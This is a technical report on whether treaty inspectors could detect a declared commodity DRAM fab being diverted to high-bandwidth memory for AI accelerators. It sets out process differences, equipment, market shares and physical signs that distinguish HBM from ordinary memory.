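# Switching Ordinary DRAM Fabs to High-Bandwidth Memory: Detection and Speed under an AI Treaty

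## HBM, memory fabs and the diversion problem

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor in nearly all leading AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models. Manufacturers build it by stacking thin chips of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory of computers and phones, and they make those chips in the same kind of plant that makes laptop memory. A state could therefore try to evade an international agreement that tracks AI chip production by reporting a plant as a maker of ordinary memory and using part of it to supply HBM for accelerators. Whether inspectors would notice, and how soon the plant could deliver, depends on how much the two manufacturing processes differ. Little published work addresses this exact question, so much of the answer is inference from process engineering and from how memory makers have switched products for commercial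 reasons.

### How a fab makes ordinary memory

DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and a transistor switches the connection to the circuitry that reads or refills it. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to keep rewriting it, which is why the memory is called "dynamic". Makers sell commodity DRAM in standard formats to any buyer, mainly as DDR5 for computers and servers and as LPDDR5, a low-power version, for phones.

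A chip plant, or fab, buys bare wafers from outside suppliers. These are silicon discs 300 mm across and less than a millimetre thick. *Introduction to Fabrication*, a training course from the American memory maker Micron, describes how they are processed. Machines lay down a film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive layer and project a pattern onto it through a mask, a quartz plate that carries one layer of the circuit at four times its final size. Other machines then etch away the exposed areas or implant atoms in them. The wafer goes through a cleaning bath and the cycle repeats. A DRAM process may use dozens of masks and more than a thousand steps, and each wafer takes 45 to 140 days to complete them. A fab's size is usually measured by its wafer starts, the number of new wafers it begins each month.

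The masks and the recipe for each step determine which DRAM product a fab makes. Most of the furnaces, etchers and baths would be the same for any DRAM product of the same generation. This is the main reason verification is difficult, since a visitor could walk past hundreds of machines without learning what the wafers inside them will become.

In Micron's example, a finished wafer holds more than a thousand dies, which are rectangles of circuitry measuring 7.5 mm by 5 mm. Testers probe every die and flag the failures before a saw cuts the wafer apart. The remaining steps are fairly simple for ordinary memory. Workers seal the good dies in plastic packages. *How is Memory Made?* (Froelich, 2019) describes how machines then solder the packaged chips onto a small circuit board to make a memory module, the stick that slots into a computer.

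Yield is the share of dies, or of finished products, that work. It affects output as much as wafer starts do, because a fab with half the yield needs twice the wafers to ship the same number of chips.

### What HBM changes

HBM uses the same kind of memory cell as ordinary DRAM but stacks the dies on top of one another. According to TrendForce's *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025), each DRAM die is about 30 to 50 micrometres thick, and the stack sits on a further die that handles communication with the processor. The memory dies are called core dies, and the one at the bottom is the base die. Through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are metal-filled vertical holes through the silicon, carry signals and power between dies. HBM4 is the newest generation in production. Its standard, published by the industry body JEDEC in April 2025, allows 4 to 16 core dies and up to 64 gigabytes per stack.

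All this effort goes into bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, compare a typical HBM4 stack with a DDR5 module. The module holds 64 gigabytes and the stack holds 48, but the stack moves 1,638 gigabytes a second, about 32 times the module's 51. The stack's memory cells are no faster, and the delay before a read begins falls in the same range for both. Each data wire in this comparison also carries the same 6.4 gigabits a second in both products. The entire difference in bandwidth comes from the number of data wires, which is 64 in the module and 2,048 in the stack.

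*Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) counts more than a thousand wires between the processor and a single stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. That is too many for an ordinary circuit board, so the stack has to sit against the edge of the processor, with both mounted on an interposer, a slab of very fine wiring. HBM therefore does not plug into a slot and cannot be upgraded later. But memory makers produce the stacks separately from the processor, and a later packaging step joins the two, as AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) explains. Finished stacks have to travel from one production line to another, usually between companies, and an agreement could try to count them at that point.

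Stacking also makes high yields harder to achieve, because one bad joint can ruin a stack of good dies. If each bond succeeds with probability *p*, a stack with *n* bonds works with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per bond, eight bonds give a yield of 92% and twelve give about 89%, though Patel and colleagues put the figure for twelve at 87%. They add that real stacks do worse still because small misalignments accumulate from layer to layer. Yields also vary widely between makers. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, cites a Reuters report that put the HBM3E yield of CXMT, China's largest memory maker, at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at the South Korean firm SK hynix.

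### Why AI accelerators use it

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and a growing record of the conversation so far. It does little arithmetic on each number, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Nvidia's H100 accelerator holds 80 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at about 3 terabytes a second, so reading all of it takes about 27 milliseconds. Two DDR5 modules could hold the same data, but reading it would take about 0.8 seconds. A server with a dozen modules working in parallel would still reach only a fifth of the H100's rate. Serving many users with each pass through memory raises the total output of either system but does not change the ratio between them.

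Processors' arithmetic speed has grown faster than their memory bandwidth for years. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Designers have responded by adding more HBM to each chip, from four stacks on Nvidia's Volta generation to eight on Blackwell and Rubin. HBM now makes up half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers.

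Some accelerators don't use HBM. Groq and Cerebras filled their chips with SRAM, a faster but much bulkier memory built into the processor itself, though both later had to add external DRAM. According to *SPAD* (2025), a paper on specialised AI hardware, Groq's design needs a large number of chips to hold a big model. An agreement that monitored only HBM would miss such machines, but it would still cover the great majority of leading accelerators, and HBM is often scarce. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, lists the HBM shortage and limited stacking capacity among the factors that have repeatedly limited accelerator production. Hidden HBM is also of little use to a state that lacks processors or the packaging lines to attach it to them, so memory would be one check among several.

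### Who makes it

The three largest DRAM makers also make almost all HBM. The HBM figures below come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The DRAM column uses later Counterpoint figures that the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reported in *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

| Maker | Share of HBM revenue, Q2 2025 | Share of HBM revenue, Q2 2026 | Share of all DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 |
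|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix (South Korea) | 64% | 50% | 29% |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 15% | 33% | 38% |
| Micron (United States) | 21% | 18% | 21% |
| CXMT (China) | not listed | not listed | 9% |

Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix since then. The bank Bernstein estimated Samsung's HBM revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Bernstein based these estimates on regional export statistics, so they are much less reliable than company accounts. A few days later, Samsung said more modestly that it believed its share of HBM had caught up with its share of DRAM, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026). All of these comparisons are based on revenue, whereas inspectors would care about wafers and stacks. The two measures can diverge when one maker sells a newer and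 more expensive generation than another.

### What counts as diversion

Suppose an agreement tracked AI chip production and required each state to declare its chip plants and the purpose and output of each. Diversion here means using one of these declared fabs to make HBM that the state does not report. Writers on export controls use the same word for smuggling, where a maker produces the stacks openly and someone later sends them to a forbidden buyer. Under a treaty, the false statement would come earlier, when the state declares what the plant makes.

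Diversion also poses a different detection problem from a secret fab. A state that builds a secret fab has to hide a large cleanroom, hundreds of machines and the power and materials they use, and inspectors have to find it. Inspectors already know where a declared fab is, and its staff, power supply and silicon deliveries all have an innocent explanation. They have to work out whether that explanation covers everything that leaves the building. A state could also make the core dies at a declared fab and stack them at an undeclared site. This still counts as diversion because the memory comes off a declared line, but catching it might require searching for the stacking site as well as inspecting the fab.

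A state's declared commitment to make much more commodity memory would be a believable cover story, because the market for that memory is growing so fast. According to the Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网, revenue from DDR memory in the third quarter of 2026 was up 500% on a year earlier, and HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell even though HBM sales nearly doubled.

This raises two questions. Can inspectors distinguish HBM production from commodity DRAM production at a plant they are allowed to visit? And how long is the switching time, from the decision to change products to the first usable HBM stacks in quantity? The switching time determines how quickly inspections must detect a switch. An annual visit that reliably catches a switch is good enough if switching takes two years, but if it takes three months, a large batch of stacks could leave the plant before the visit.

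The speed of a switch to HBM and the ease of detecting it may both differ between the wafer fab and the facility where the dies are stacked. Some of the extra work for HBM happens on the wafer, among a thousand steps that commodity memory also needs, so a plant could hide it comparatively well. Stacking is a separate operation with its own equipment, and most commodity memory never goes through it. An inspector might therefore learn little at the wafer fab but a great deal at the stacking facility, if the agreement gives access to it.

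The industry already splits the work this way. Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong, a province south of its main wafer fabs, and Bernstein could use that province's exports as a proxy for the company's HBM sales. In China, Patel and colleagues describe an HBM effort for Huawei in which one company, XMC, makes the wafers and another, SJSemi, packages them. Base dies can come from a third place. SK hynix works with the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC on base dies for HBM4, so parts of a single stack can come from different countries. The process also allows a maker to stack its dies outside the country where they were made. Wafers are thin and light and travel in boxes of 25, so it is risky to assume that a treaty's access rights would cover the places they are sent.

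### Three starting points

Switching time also depends on what the maker already has when it decides to cheat. Three cases cover most of the range. They apply to individual plants as well as companies, since a firm may be well equipped at one site and poorly equipped at another.

In case A, the maker already has an HBM design, the tools for forming TSVs and working stacking lines, as SK hynix, Samsung and Micron do at their HBM sites. The switch is then mostly a matter of scheduling, and such firms do move capacity between products. 권 cites TrendForce's finding that SK hynix switched some HBM capacity to DDR5 and LPDDR5 in 2026 after its HBM4 fell behind schedule. But a wafer that has gone through DDR5 masks cannot become an HBM wafer, so the maker has to start a new batch. Based on Micron's range of production times per wafer, the maker would wait roughly 45 to 140 days before stacking could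 begin, unless it had already quietly built up a stock of HBM wafers.

In case B the maker has a proven design but too few tools. One of the same three firms would be in this position if it wanted to convert a fab that had only made DDR5. Patel and colleagues identify TSV equipment as the main bottleneck in such conversions, which is why the industry now measures HBM capacity by TSV capacity, the number of wafers a month that a maker can put through the TSV steps. The speed of the conversion depends on how quickly the equipment can be ordered, delivered and installed, and an outsider has some chance of seeing each of these events.

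In case C the maker has neither the design nor the tools. Nanya, a Taiwanese company with about 2% of DRAM revenue and no entry in Counterpoint's HBM table, is probably the nearest current example. CXMT started in case C and has since moved some way towards case B, with the low yields already mentioned. Money and machines can shorten the wait only so much, because the maker also has to learn to design a die that can pass power up a stack and to bond a dozen such dies without ruining the stack.

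## How HBM production departs from ordinary DRAM production

An HBM core die goes through nearly the same operations in the fab as a DDR5 die. The first difference is the design, which the maker fixes before starting the first wafer. Most of the others come after the fab has finished its main work. Memory makers keep their recipes secret, but they and their equipment suppliers publish the order of the steps, and the published accounts agree on most of the points relevant to this comparison.

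### A different die from the first mask

HBM core dies are made with the same families of DRAM process as commodity memory. *Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (Hsu, 2025) reports that SK hynix makes its HBM4 dies on its 1b process, Micron on 1-beta and Samsung on 1c, which are industry names for DRAM generations. HBM uses the same memory cells as commodity DRAM and the same machines to form them, but the rest of the die needs its own design and set of masks.

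HBM has a much wider interface than ordinary DRAM. SK hynix described its HBM stacks at Hot Chips, a chip design conference, in August 2026. Four dies at a time share the whole interface, according to ServeTheHome's live notes from the talk, *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). If HBM4 keeps that arrangement, each core die handles 512 of the stack's 2,048 data lines, while the DDR5 die in Hsu's comparison has four.

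Each via, and a margin around it, also takes up silicon that could otherwise hold memory cells. The margin is needed because copper and silicon expand differently, and the resulting stress changes the current in nearby transistors. UMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, measured this change on logic chips with vias 6 micrometres wide. It fell below 3% at a distance of 5 micrometres, so designers have to keep sensitive circuitry at least that far away. SK hynix lists more than 20,000 vias for an HBM4 part measuring 12.8 mm by 11 mm. If all of them pass through one die, and sit 40 micrometres apart as Patel and colleagues report for current stacks, the via fields would cover about 32 square millimetres, nearly a quarter of the die. At a spacing of 18 micrometres, the limit SK hynix gives for its present bonding method, they would cover less than 5%. The true share is probably between the two.

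All this lowers the bit density, the amount of data that fits on a given area. Patel and colleagues compare two SK hynix products made on the same 1z process and find 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre for DDR4 and 0.16 for HBM3. At those densities, an HBM3 die needs 85% more silicon than a DDR4 die of equal capacity. In TechPowerUp's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*, TrendForce estimates a much smaller difference, with HBM dies 35–45% larger than DDR5 dies of the same process and capacity. Part of the gap between the two figures may come from their different baselines, since DDR5 dies carry some circuitry that DDR4 dies lack.

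Supplying power is another design problem, because every die except the top one has to pass current to the dies above it, and refreshing the memory cells draws a lot of current. In HBM3E, SK hynix spread its power vias around the die instead of grouping them in two banks. Patel and colleagues report that this raised the number of vias almost sixfold and cut the voltage lost on one of the supply lines by up to 75%. They describe via layout as proprietary and as one of the main differences between the makers' products.

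The base die is another separate product. Through HBM3E, makers built it on a DRAM process. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) describes the change in HBM4 to a logic process, the kind used to make processors, but Hsu's list shows that suppliers differ. Samsung makes HBM4 base dies on its own 4-nanometre logic line and SK hynix buys 12-nanometre ones from TSMC, while Micron makes a simpler design with flat transistors at its plant in Hiroshima. Hsu expects all three to need FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin, for the next version, HBM4E. Neither SK hynix nor Micron can make these. A state that wanted the newest HBM would therefore need a logic fab as well as a memory fab, though it could probably make every die in an HBM3E stack on declared DRAM lines.

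### Making the vias in the fab

An HBM wafer, like an ordinary DRAM wafer, gets its transistors and capacitors first and its metal wiring later. IEEE's *Through-silicon Vias* distinguishes three points at which the vias can be added: "via-first" is before the transistors, "via-middle" is between the transistors and the metal wiring, and "via-last" is after everything else. Hsu reports that every HBM supplier uses via-middle.

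This choice largely determines where HBM is made. The holes have to be made partway through the fab's own process, so a maker cannot finish a batch of wafers and then decide to send them out for vias. Via-last would allow that in principle, but IEEE notes that it limits how narrow and deep the holes can be. It would not work on DDR5 wafers either, because the DDR5 design leaves no space for the holes, which would cut through working circuits.

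In SK hynix's published account of the via-middle process, workers wait until the transistors, and presumably the capacitors, are in place, then cover the wafer with a hard mask, a tough film with openings where the vias will go. A plasma etcher then cuts holes through the openings. Applied Materials, an American chipmaking equipment supplier, gives 5 micrometres as the current standard via width and expects widths of 3 micrometres or less in future. UMC's vias were 54 micrometres deep, nine times their width. The wafer is about 775 micrometres thick, so the holes end well inside the silicon at this stage.

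A deposition machine next grows a thin insulating liner, usually an oxide, from gas on the walls of each hole. The liner keeps copper from contaminating the silicon. This step is difficult because the film has to be even all the way down a narrow hole, and the machine has to work at a low temperature that the finished transistors can survive. A sputtering tool then adds a metal barrier and a thin "seed" layer on which copper can grow. An electroplating bath fills the holes with copper, leaving voids if the seed is patchy, and a polisher removes the copper outside the holes. The wafer then returns to the ordinary DRAM process to receive its wiring.

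UMC's presentation described its vias as relying on existing chipmaking tools and skills, with only the size of the holes new to fab practice. Patel and colleagues, however, list etchers, deposition tools and platers among the equipment that a maker has to add when it converts DDR capacity to HBM. Both are probably right. A fab that has only made DDR5 already owns machines of these types, and engineers could perhaps use them to make a few trial wafers. Volume production needs etchers that can cut such deep holes quickly, and enough extra capacity that via work doesn't delay the fab's other work.

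Some HBM wafers can skip part of this extra processing. Makers leave the top die in a stack thicker so that it survives handling. Patel and colleagues note that this die also needs no vias and only one set of bumps, because there is nothing above it to supply with power or data. In a stack of twelve core dies, one could therefore come from a wafer that never passes through a via etcher, though that wafer still carries the HBM design. An estimate of HBM output based only on via tools would then miss about 8% of the core dies.

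### From finished wafer to tested stack

At this point a commodity DRAM wafer is nearly finished, but an HBM wafer still needs contacts on both faces and must be thinned by more than 90%.

SK hynix then describes making the bumps, tiny solder-tipped pillars that will join one die to the next. Workers coat the front of the wafer with an unusually thick light-sensitive layer, open holes in it, plate copper and then a tin-silver solder into the holes, and strip the layer away. The HBM-like stack built for *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) had bumps 20 micrometres wide at a spacing of 40 micrometres.

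The wafer then needs support. In ordinary packaging, a thinned wafer goes straight onto a taped frame that keeps it from warping. The back of an HBM wafer still has to go through plating and lithography, and a taped frame doesn't fit the machines for those steps. A temporary bonder therefore glues the front of the wafer to a second, "carrier" wafer so that the pair can go through normal wafer equipment. Before bonding, a saw trims the wafer's rim, because grinding would otherwise leave a sharp edge that could chip and crack, ruining the wafer.

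With the carrier attached, a grinder thins the wafer from the back, and etching then exposes the buried ends of the copper vias, a step called the via reveal. Applied Materials describes a machine that coats the thinned surface with a film whose tension counteracts warping. Further plating then forms bumps or pads over the exposed vias. The pattern on the back has to line up with features on the hidden front, and a lithography machine can align the two using infrared light, which passes through silicon. GINTI's *200mm/300mm Silicon-Based TSV Fab Process Modules*, an equipment list from a research line at Tohoku University in Japan, includes a machine with this capability.

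Removing the carrier is one of the riskier steps because the wafer is now thinner than a sheet of paper. Makers can use heat, a laser, a solvent or mechanical force. The equipment maker EVG markets a laser method as a direct replacement for mechanical release in HBM production, according to its announcement in Semiconductor Digest. Makers then return to the conventional process, mounting the wafer on a taped frame and sawing it into dies.

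Unlike the core dies, the base dies stay together as a whole wafer on its own carrier, and machines stack the separate core dies on top of them. When all the stacks are complete, a press moulds epoxy over the entire wafer. Workers then remove the carrier, grind the moulded wafer to its final height and saw it into finished stacks. SK hynix tests each stack before shipping it, because a faulty one would waste an expensive interposer and perhaps the processor beside it. A stack that passes is called a "known good stacked die".

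### Nineteen steps in seven hundred

According to Applied Materials' *HBM*, processing a wafer for HBM takes about 19 steps more than the roughly 700 for a conventional DRAM, an increase of less than 3%. Ten steps on the front of the wafer form the vias and the front bumps, and nine on the back reveal the vias and form the second set of bumps.

The figure of 19 steps comes from a vendor with a large stake in the subject. The company says it supplies equipment for about three-quarters of the steps and receives more than half of all spending on HBM packaging process equipment. It doesn't define a step, and Micron's training course gives a count of more than a thousand for DRAM, so the total depends on what counts as a step. The 19 are "materials engineering steps", and the company's breakdown stops at the bumps on the back. It leaves out dicing, stacking, moulding and stack testing, which differ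 most from the packaging of ordinary memory. The count therefore understates the extra work HBM takes.

SK hynix places front-bump formation in packaging, so fewer than ten of the steps that HBM adds have to happen among the 700 in the fab. On these figures, an HBM wafer and a commodity DRAM wafer share about 99% of their fab steps.

The table below follows one core wafer and then the stack. SK hynix, Patel and colleagues, and GINTI are the main sources for the tools and usual sites. The entries on whether a commodity producer already owns each tool, in its fab or at its packaging site, are mostly inferred from how these sources describe conventional packaging and the equipment a conversion adds.

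| Step | Main tools | Does a commodity DRAM maker already have them? | Usual site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors and capacitors | Lithography, etching, deposition, furnaces | Yes | Fab |
| Via etch | Deep silicon etcher | Etchers, but rarely for holes this deep | Fab |
| Insulating liner | Low-temperature deposition tool | Similar tools | Fab |
| Barrier, seed and copper fill | Sputtering tool for deep holes, electroplater | Similar tools, but too few | Fab |
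| Polishing | Chemical-mechanical polisher | Yes | Fab |
| Metal wiring | Lithography, etching, deposition, plating | Yes | Fab |
| Front bumps | Thick-resist lithography, plater, stripper | Only if its other products use bumps | Packaging site |
| Edge trim | Dicing saw | Saws, but not for this purpose | Packaging site |
| Carrier attachment | Temporary wafer bonder | No | Packaging site |
| Thinning and via reveal | Grinder, polisher, etcher | Grinders only | Packaging site |
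| Back bumps or pads | Bumping tools, infrared alignment | No | Packaging site |
| Carrier release | Debonder, cleaner | No | Packaging site |
| Dicing | Saw, taped frames | Yes | Packaging site |
| Stacking | Thermocompression bonder, or placement machine and reflow oven | Reflow ovens, but not bonders of this precision | Packaging site |
| Underfill and moulding | Film laminator or wafer-sized moulding press | Ordinary moulding presses | Packaging site |
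| Stack test | Wafer tester with probes for fine bumps | Testers, but not set up for stacks | Packaging site |

The clearest "no" entries are the temporary bonder, the debonder and the tools for the back of the wafer, which are all normally outside the fab. Most of the differences inside the fab are differences of degree.

The third column has an important exception, since some memory with vias is not HBM. Asia Business Daily's *Both Samsung and SK Hynix Say "Packaging Is Important"* mentions that SK hynix has mass-produced "3DS" memory, which uses vias to stack DRAM dies for products that need high capacity. A maker of such memory would have via etchers, temporary bonders and debonders for an innocent reason, so finding them at a declared plant would not prove that the plant made HBM.

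### How the dies are joined

HBM makers differ most in how they join the stacked dies, which determines the machines they need for stacking. SK hynix uses mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF). In its basic form, a machine places all the dies loosely on top of one another, an oven melts every solder joint at once, and liquid epoxy then fills the gaps and encases the stack in one step. This mainly requires placement machines, ovens and a moulding press. In Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars*, an executive of the packaging company Amkor calls reflow relatively cheap and says the industry has a large stock of the equipment.

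Samsung and Micron use thermocompression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF). Workers laminate a film over the bumps before dicing. A bonder then presses each die into place and heats it, to more than 300 °C in Hsu's account, so that the solder joins while the film flows around it. Every layer needs its own cycle of heat and pressure. SK hynix's written account calls thermocompression slow for this reason, and Hsu agrees, as do Patel and colleagues. ServeTheHome credits it with high productivity, but in live notes that warn of typos. If thermocompression is slower, a plant needs more bonders for the same output.

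All three makers appear to use thermocompression bonders, although in theory a line using reflow might contain none. Patel and colleagues write that SK hynix has been able to sidestep the technique, but Hsu describes an "advanced" version of MR-MUF that SK hynix adopted for stacks of twelve. In this version, a bonder first fixes each layer with gentle heat and pressure, and the oven then finishes all the joints together. SK hynix's purchases support Hsu's account. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places 44.2bn Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi* (2026) describes an order for thermocompression bonders for HBM4, which SK hynix is expected to install at its packaging site in Cheongju. Chiang's *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (2026) reports that Hanmi, the South Korean supplier, was still showing its TC Bonder 4 as the machine for HBM4 production in October.

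A plant also depends on the supplier of these machines to maintain them. When Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix in April 2025 during a dispute over orders, Patel and colleagues judged that SK hynix was months or even weeks from being unable to ship HBM. A hidden stacking line would need either similar support from the supplier or its own engineers who could maintain the machines.

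Hybrid bonding would change the equipment much more. It uses no solder bumps. A machine brings two very flat surfaces of copper and oxide together at room temperature, and heating them above 200 °C then fuses oxide to oxide and copper to copper. This removes the underfill step but requires more polishing, cleaning and surface treatment, since a single particle can spoil the bond. Samsung's equipment subsidiary Semes is developing one machine that combines plasma treatment, cleaning, bonding and inspection, according to 권 (2026), in *세메스 "HBM5 이후 하이브리드 본딩 툴 본격 사용"*. Test probes also shed particles, so UMC polishes the surface again between testing and bonding, according to a UMC director in Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*. The old machines might still be needed, because some companies are exploring stacks in which hybrid bonding joins dies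 in pairs and ordinary bumps join the pairs.

HBM4 still uses bumps. SK hynix has twelve-die stacks in mass production and sixteen-die stacks in testing with customers, and is keeping MR-MUF for both. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the company does not expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E, which would put it at HBM5 at the earliest. *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026) says that cost and process control could delay it further. JEDEC made hybrid bonding less urgent by raising the permitted stack height from 720 to 775 micrometres, which left room for bumps between sixteen dies.

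The height of a stack is limited, so adding dies demands more of the thinning tools as well as the bonders. Tom's Hardware says the core dies in a stack of sixteen are about 50 micrometres thick. Sixteen dies of that thickness would take up 800 micrometres before adding a base die or any gaps, which is too tall, so the figure can't be right for the whole stack. Hsu's estimate of 20 to 25 micrometres per die, with gaps of about 5, does fit. A maker that can already produce stacks of eight or twelve may therefore need better grinders and carriers, and more time, to reach sixteen.

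### What a process description leaves out

Companies do not always carry out each step where a standard flow chart places it. SK hynix's Cheongju campus mainly made flash memory, which is used for storage, while its DRAM came from Icheon. Yet TrendForce, citing Yonhap, reports that SK hynix installed via equipment in M15, an existing Cheongju fab, before it finished its new HBM plant next door. Vias must be made before the metal wiring, so SK hynix may have moved half-finished DRAM wafers between the two cities. Or M15 may have housed only the tools for the via reveal, which the industry also calls TSV equipment. Either would fit the general process, but an inspector would need to know which was true to decide where to look.

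The boundary between fab and packaging site can move too. Amkor's *Through Silicon Via (TSV)* (2018) shows the packaging company taking wafers with buried vias from a fab, then exposing the vias and adding the back bumps itself, as a "middle" stage between fab and packaging. Those wafers were interposers, but companies could divide the work the same way for memory. The big memory makers are putting up separate buildings for the later steps. Micron chose a site for HBM packaging next to its existing plants in Singapore. In April 2026 SK hynix broke ground in Cheongju on a plant with three floors for wafer-level packaging and seven for wafer testing. Neither outsourcing these steps nor housing them separately is technically necessary, and makers could also do the stacking inside the fab.

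The list of steps also doesn't show how well a plant carries them out. Samsung began mass production of HBM4 in February 2026 with a yield below 60%. By August the yield was approaching 80%, according to a Seoul Economic Daily report that TrendForce summarises. That is at least a third more working product from the same number of wafers, with no sign that Samsung had changed the basic sequence of steps. Companies usually don't disclose their yields. SK hynix didn't when it announced that it had verified a stack of twelve dies with hybrid bonding, as Zafar notes in *SK hynix verifies 12 die hybrid bonded HBM stack*. An outsider who knew every machine in a stacking hall would still have only a rough idea of how many good stacks it produced.

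## Physical signs that separate HBM from commodity memory

HBM and commodity memory start from identical blank wafers, but a finished HBM stack looks quite different from a commodity memory chip. The signs of HBM build up as a wafer moves through production, so what inspectors can learn depends on the stage at which they take samples. The published measurements come from finished products that engineers took apart. The first row of the table below relies on these measurements, and the other rows are inferences from the order of the production steps and the design of finished dies.

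| Stage | What would identify HBM | How to see it | What else it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished stack | 4 to 16 thin memory dies on a base die, with fine bumps underneath | X-ray, cross-section, electrical test | Very little |
| Thinned wafer with exposed vias | Thousands of copper contacts per die on the back | Ordinary microscope | Stacked server memory, until someone counts the vias |
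| Full-thickness wafer with buried vias | Thousands of copper columns per die that end inside the silicon | Infrared microscope, X-ray, cross-section | Stacked server memory, until someone counts the vias |
| Patterned wafer before the via step | HBM die layout, with gaps left for vias | Optical or electron microscope, comparison with a reference design | An unfamiliar commodity design |
| Blank wafer | Nothing | No method | Any DRAM product |

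### Finished stacks

TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and sells the measurements, has analysed HBM from all three big makers. *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* describes a stack of twelve DRAM dies and one base die from an AMD accelerator. *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* reports the via density, connection spacing and bonding materials of a twelve-layer Micron stack. *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* identifies the part number and process generation of an SK hynix HBM3 die extracted from an Nvidia processor. A commodity chip is much simpler inside. Each memory package on the DDR5 module that TechInsights examined for *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics* held a single die.

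Most of this work destroys the sample. The research company Yole Group, for example, cut through an SK hynix HBM3 package in several places and photographed the layers with optical and electron microscopes. Inspectors could probably count the layers by X-ray without damaging the sample, since researchers have used 3D X-ray imaging to measure the bumps inside an HBM-like stack. An electrical test would confirm the capacity and speed, but the tester must be able to contact very fine bumps.

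Finding HBM at a plant wouldn't prove that the plant made it. Patel and colleagues describe buyers in China who import processor packages, desolder the HBM and reuse it. Loose stacks at a memory plant could have come from this trade. The die layout would help show who made them, because each maker has its own layout and commercial laboratories have already imaged many of them.

### Unfinished wafers

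An ordinary microscope should be enough to identify a thinned HBM wafer, because its back has thousands of copper contacts per die. Makers thin commodity wafers too, but leave their backs bare. If makers move to hybrid bonding, the contacts on HBM wafers will be flat copper pads instead of bumps, and inspectors could count those.

Vias are harder to see before thinning. Metal wiring covers their tops, and if they are as deep as the ones UMC made, more than 700 micrometres of silicon lies beneath them. Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength of a little over a micrometre, which is short enough to show vias 5 micrometres wide. Inspectors should therefore be able to count the vias with an infrared microscope aimed at the back of the wafer. If the image is unclear, they could cut one wafer and look at the vias from the side.

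A patterned wafer that hasn't reached the via step has no copper columns to count, so inspectors would have to rely on the design of the die. Die size is the easiest feature to check. The bit density that Patel and colleagues report for SK hynix's HBM3 implies a 16-gigabit die of about 100 square millimetres. Choe, in *Industry-leading DDR5 Technology*, measured three early DDR5 dies of the same capacity at 66 to 75 square millimetres. The later SK hynix DDR5 die that TechInsights examined covers 53. A wafer holds roughly 640 of the HBM3 dies or 1,250 of the later DDR5 dies, a difference that would be obvious in a photograph.

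But commodity dies can also be large. TechInsights' *Revolutionary 32 Gb DRAM Chip* describes a Micron DDR5 die with twice the usual capacity and a much larger area. At the density of SK hynix's later DDR5 die, 32 gigabits would occupy about 105 square millimetres, almost the same area as the HBM3 die. A large die is therefore a reason to look more closely, but by itself it is weak evidence of HBM production.

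The layout is a better guide, because the circuitry already has gaps where the vias will go, and ordinary DDR5 dies don't have these gaps. By the HBM4 figures in the previous section, they might cover 5% to 25% of the die. TechInsights has mapped both kinds of die with the same optical, X-ray and electron-microscope methods. *Samsung K4C6E1K6MB 3rd Gen. 16Gb HBM2E DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* covers an HBM2E die from an Intel server processor, and *SK hynix H5CG4XBX D1b DDR5 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* covers a commodity die. Half-finished wafers lack the wiring shown in these images, but their memory arrays and gaps would be in the same places.

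Inspectors could also check the enlarged patterns on the masks without using up any wafers. The plant controls the labels and serial numbers, so inspectors would need to compare the pattern itself with the declared product. Makers treat these patterns as trade secrets, so access would have to be negotiated.

### Stacked server memory and other products with vias

Products other than HBM also contain vias. In 2015 Samsung introduced a 128-gigabyte server module built from stacks of DDR4 dies joined by vias, similar to SK hynix's 3DS memory. Makers also sell stacked DDR5 for servers. Some image sensors use vias, as do the interposers that connect processors to HBM. Inspectors who treated every via as evidence of HBM would raise many false alarms, and a state could exploit this by declaring a stacked server memory line as cover.

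Counting the vias is mostly enough to tell HBM from commodity memory in wafers and finished products. Samsung put more than 5,000 vias, including spares, into each die of its HBM2, which the company said was more than 36 times the number in a stacked DDR4 die of the same capacity. That implies about 140 vias in the DDR4 die. Samsung's later twelve-die stack had more than 60,000 vias, also about 5,000 per die. SK hynix has since doubled its vias to carry more data lines, according to ServeTheHome, so the gap has probably widened.

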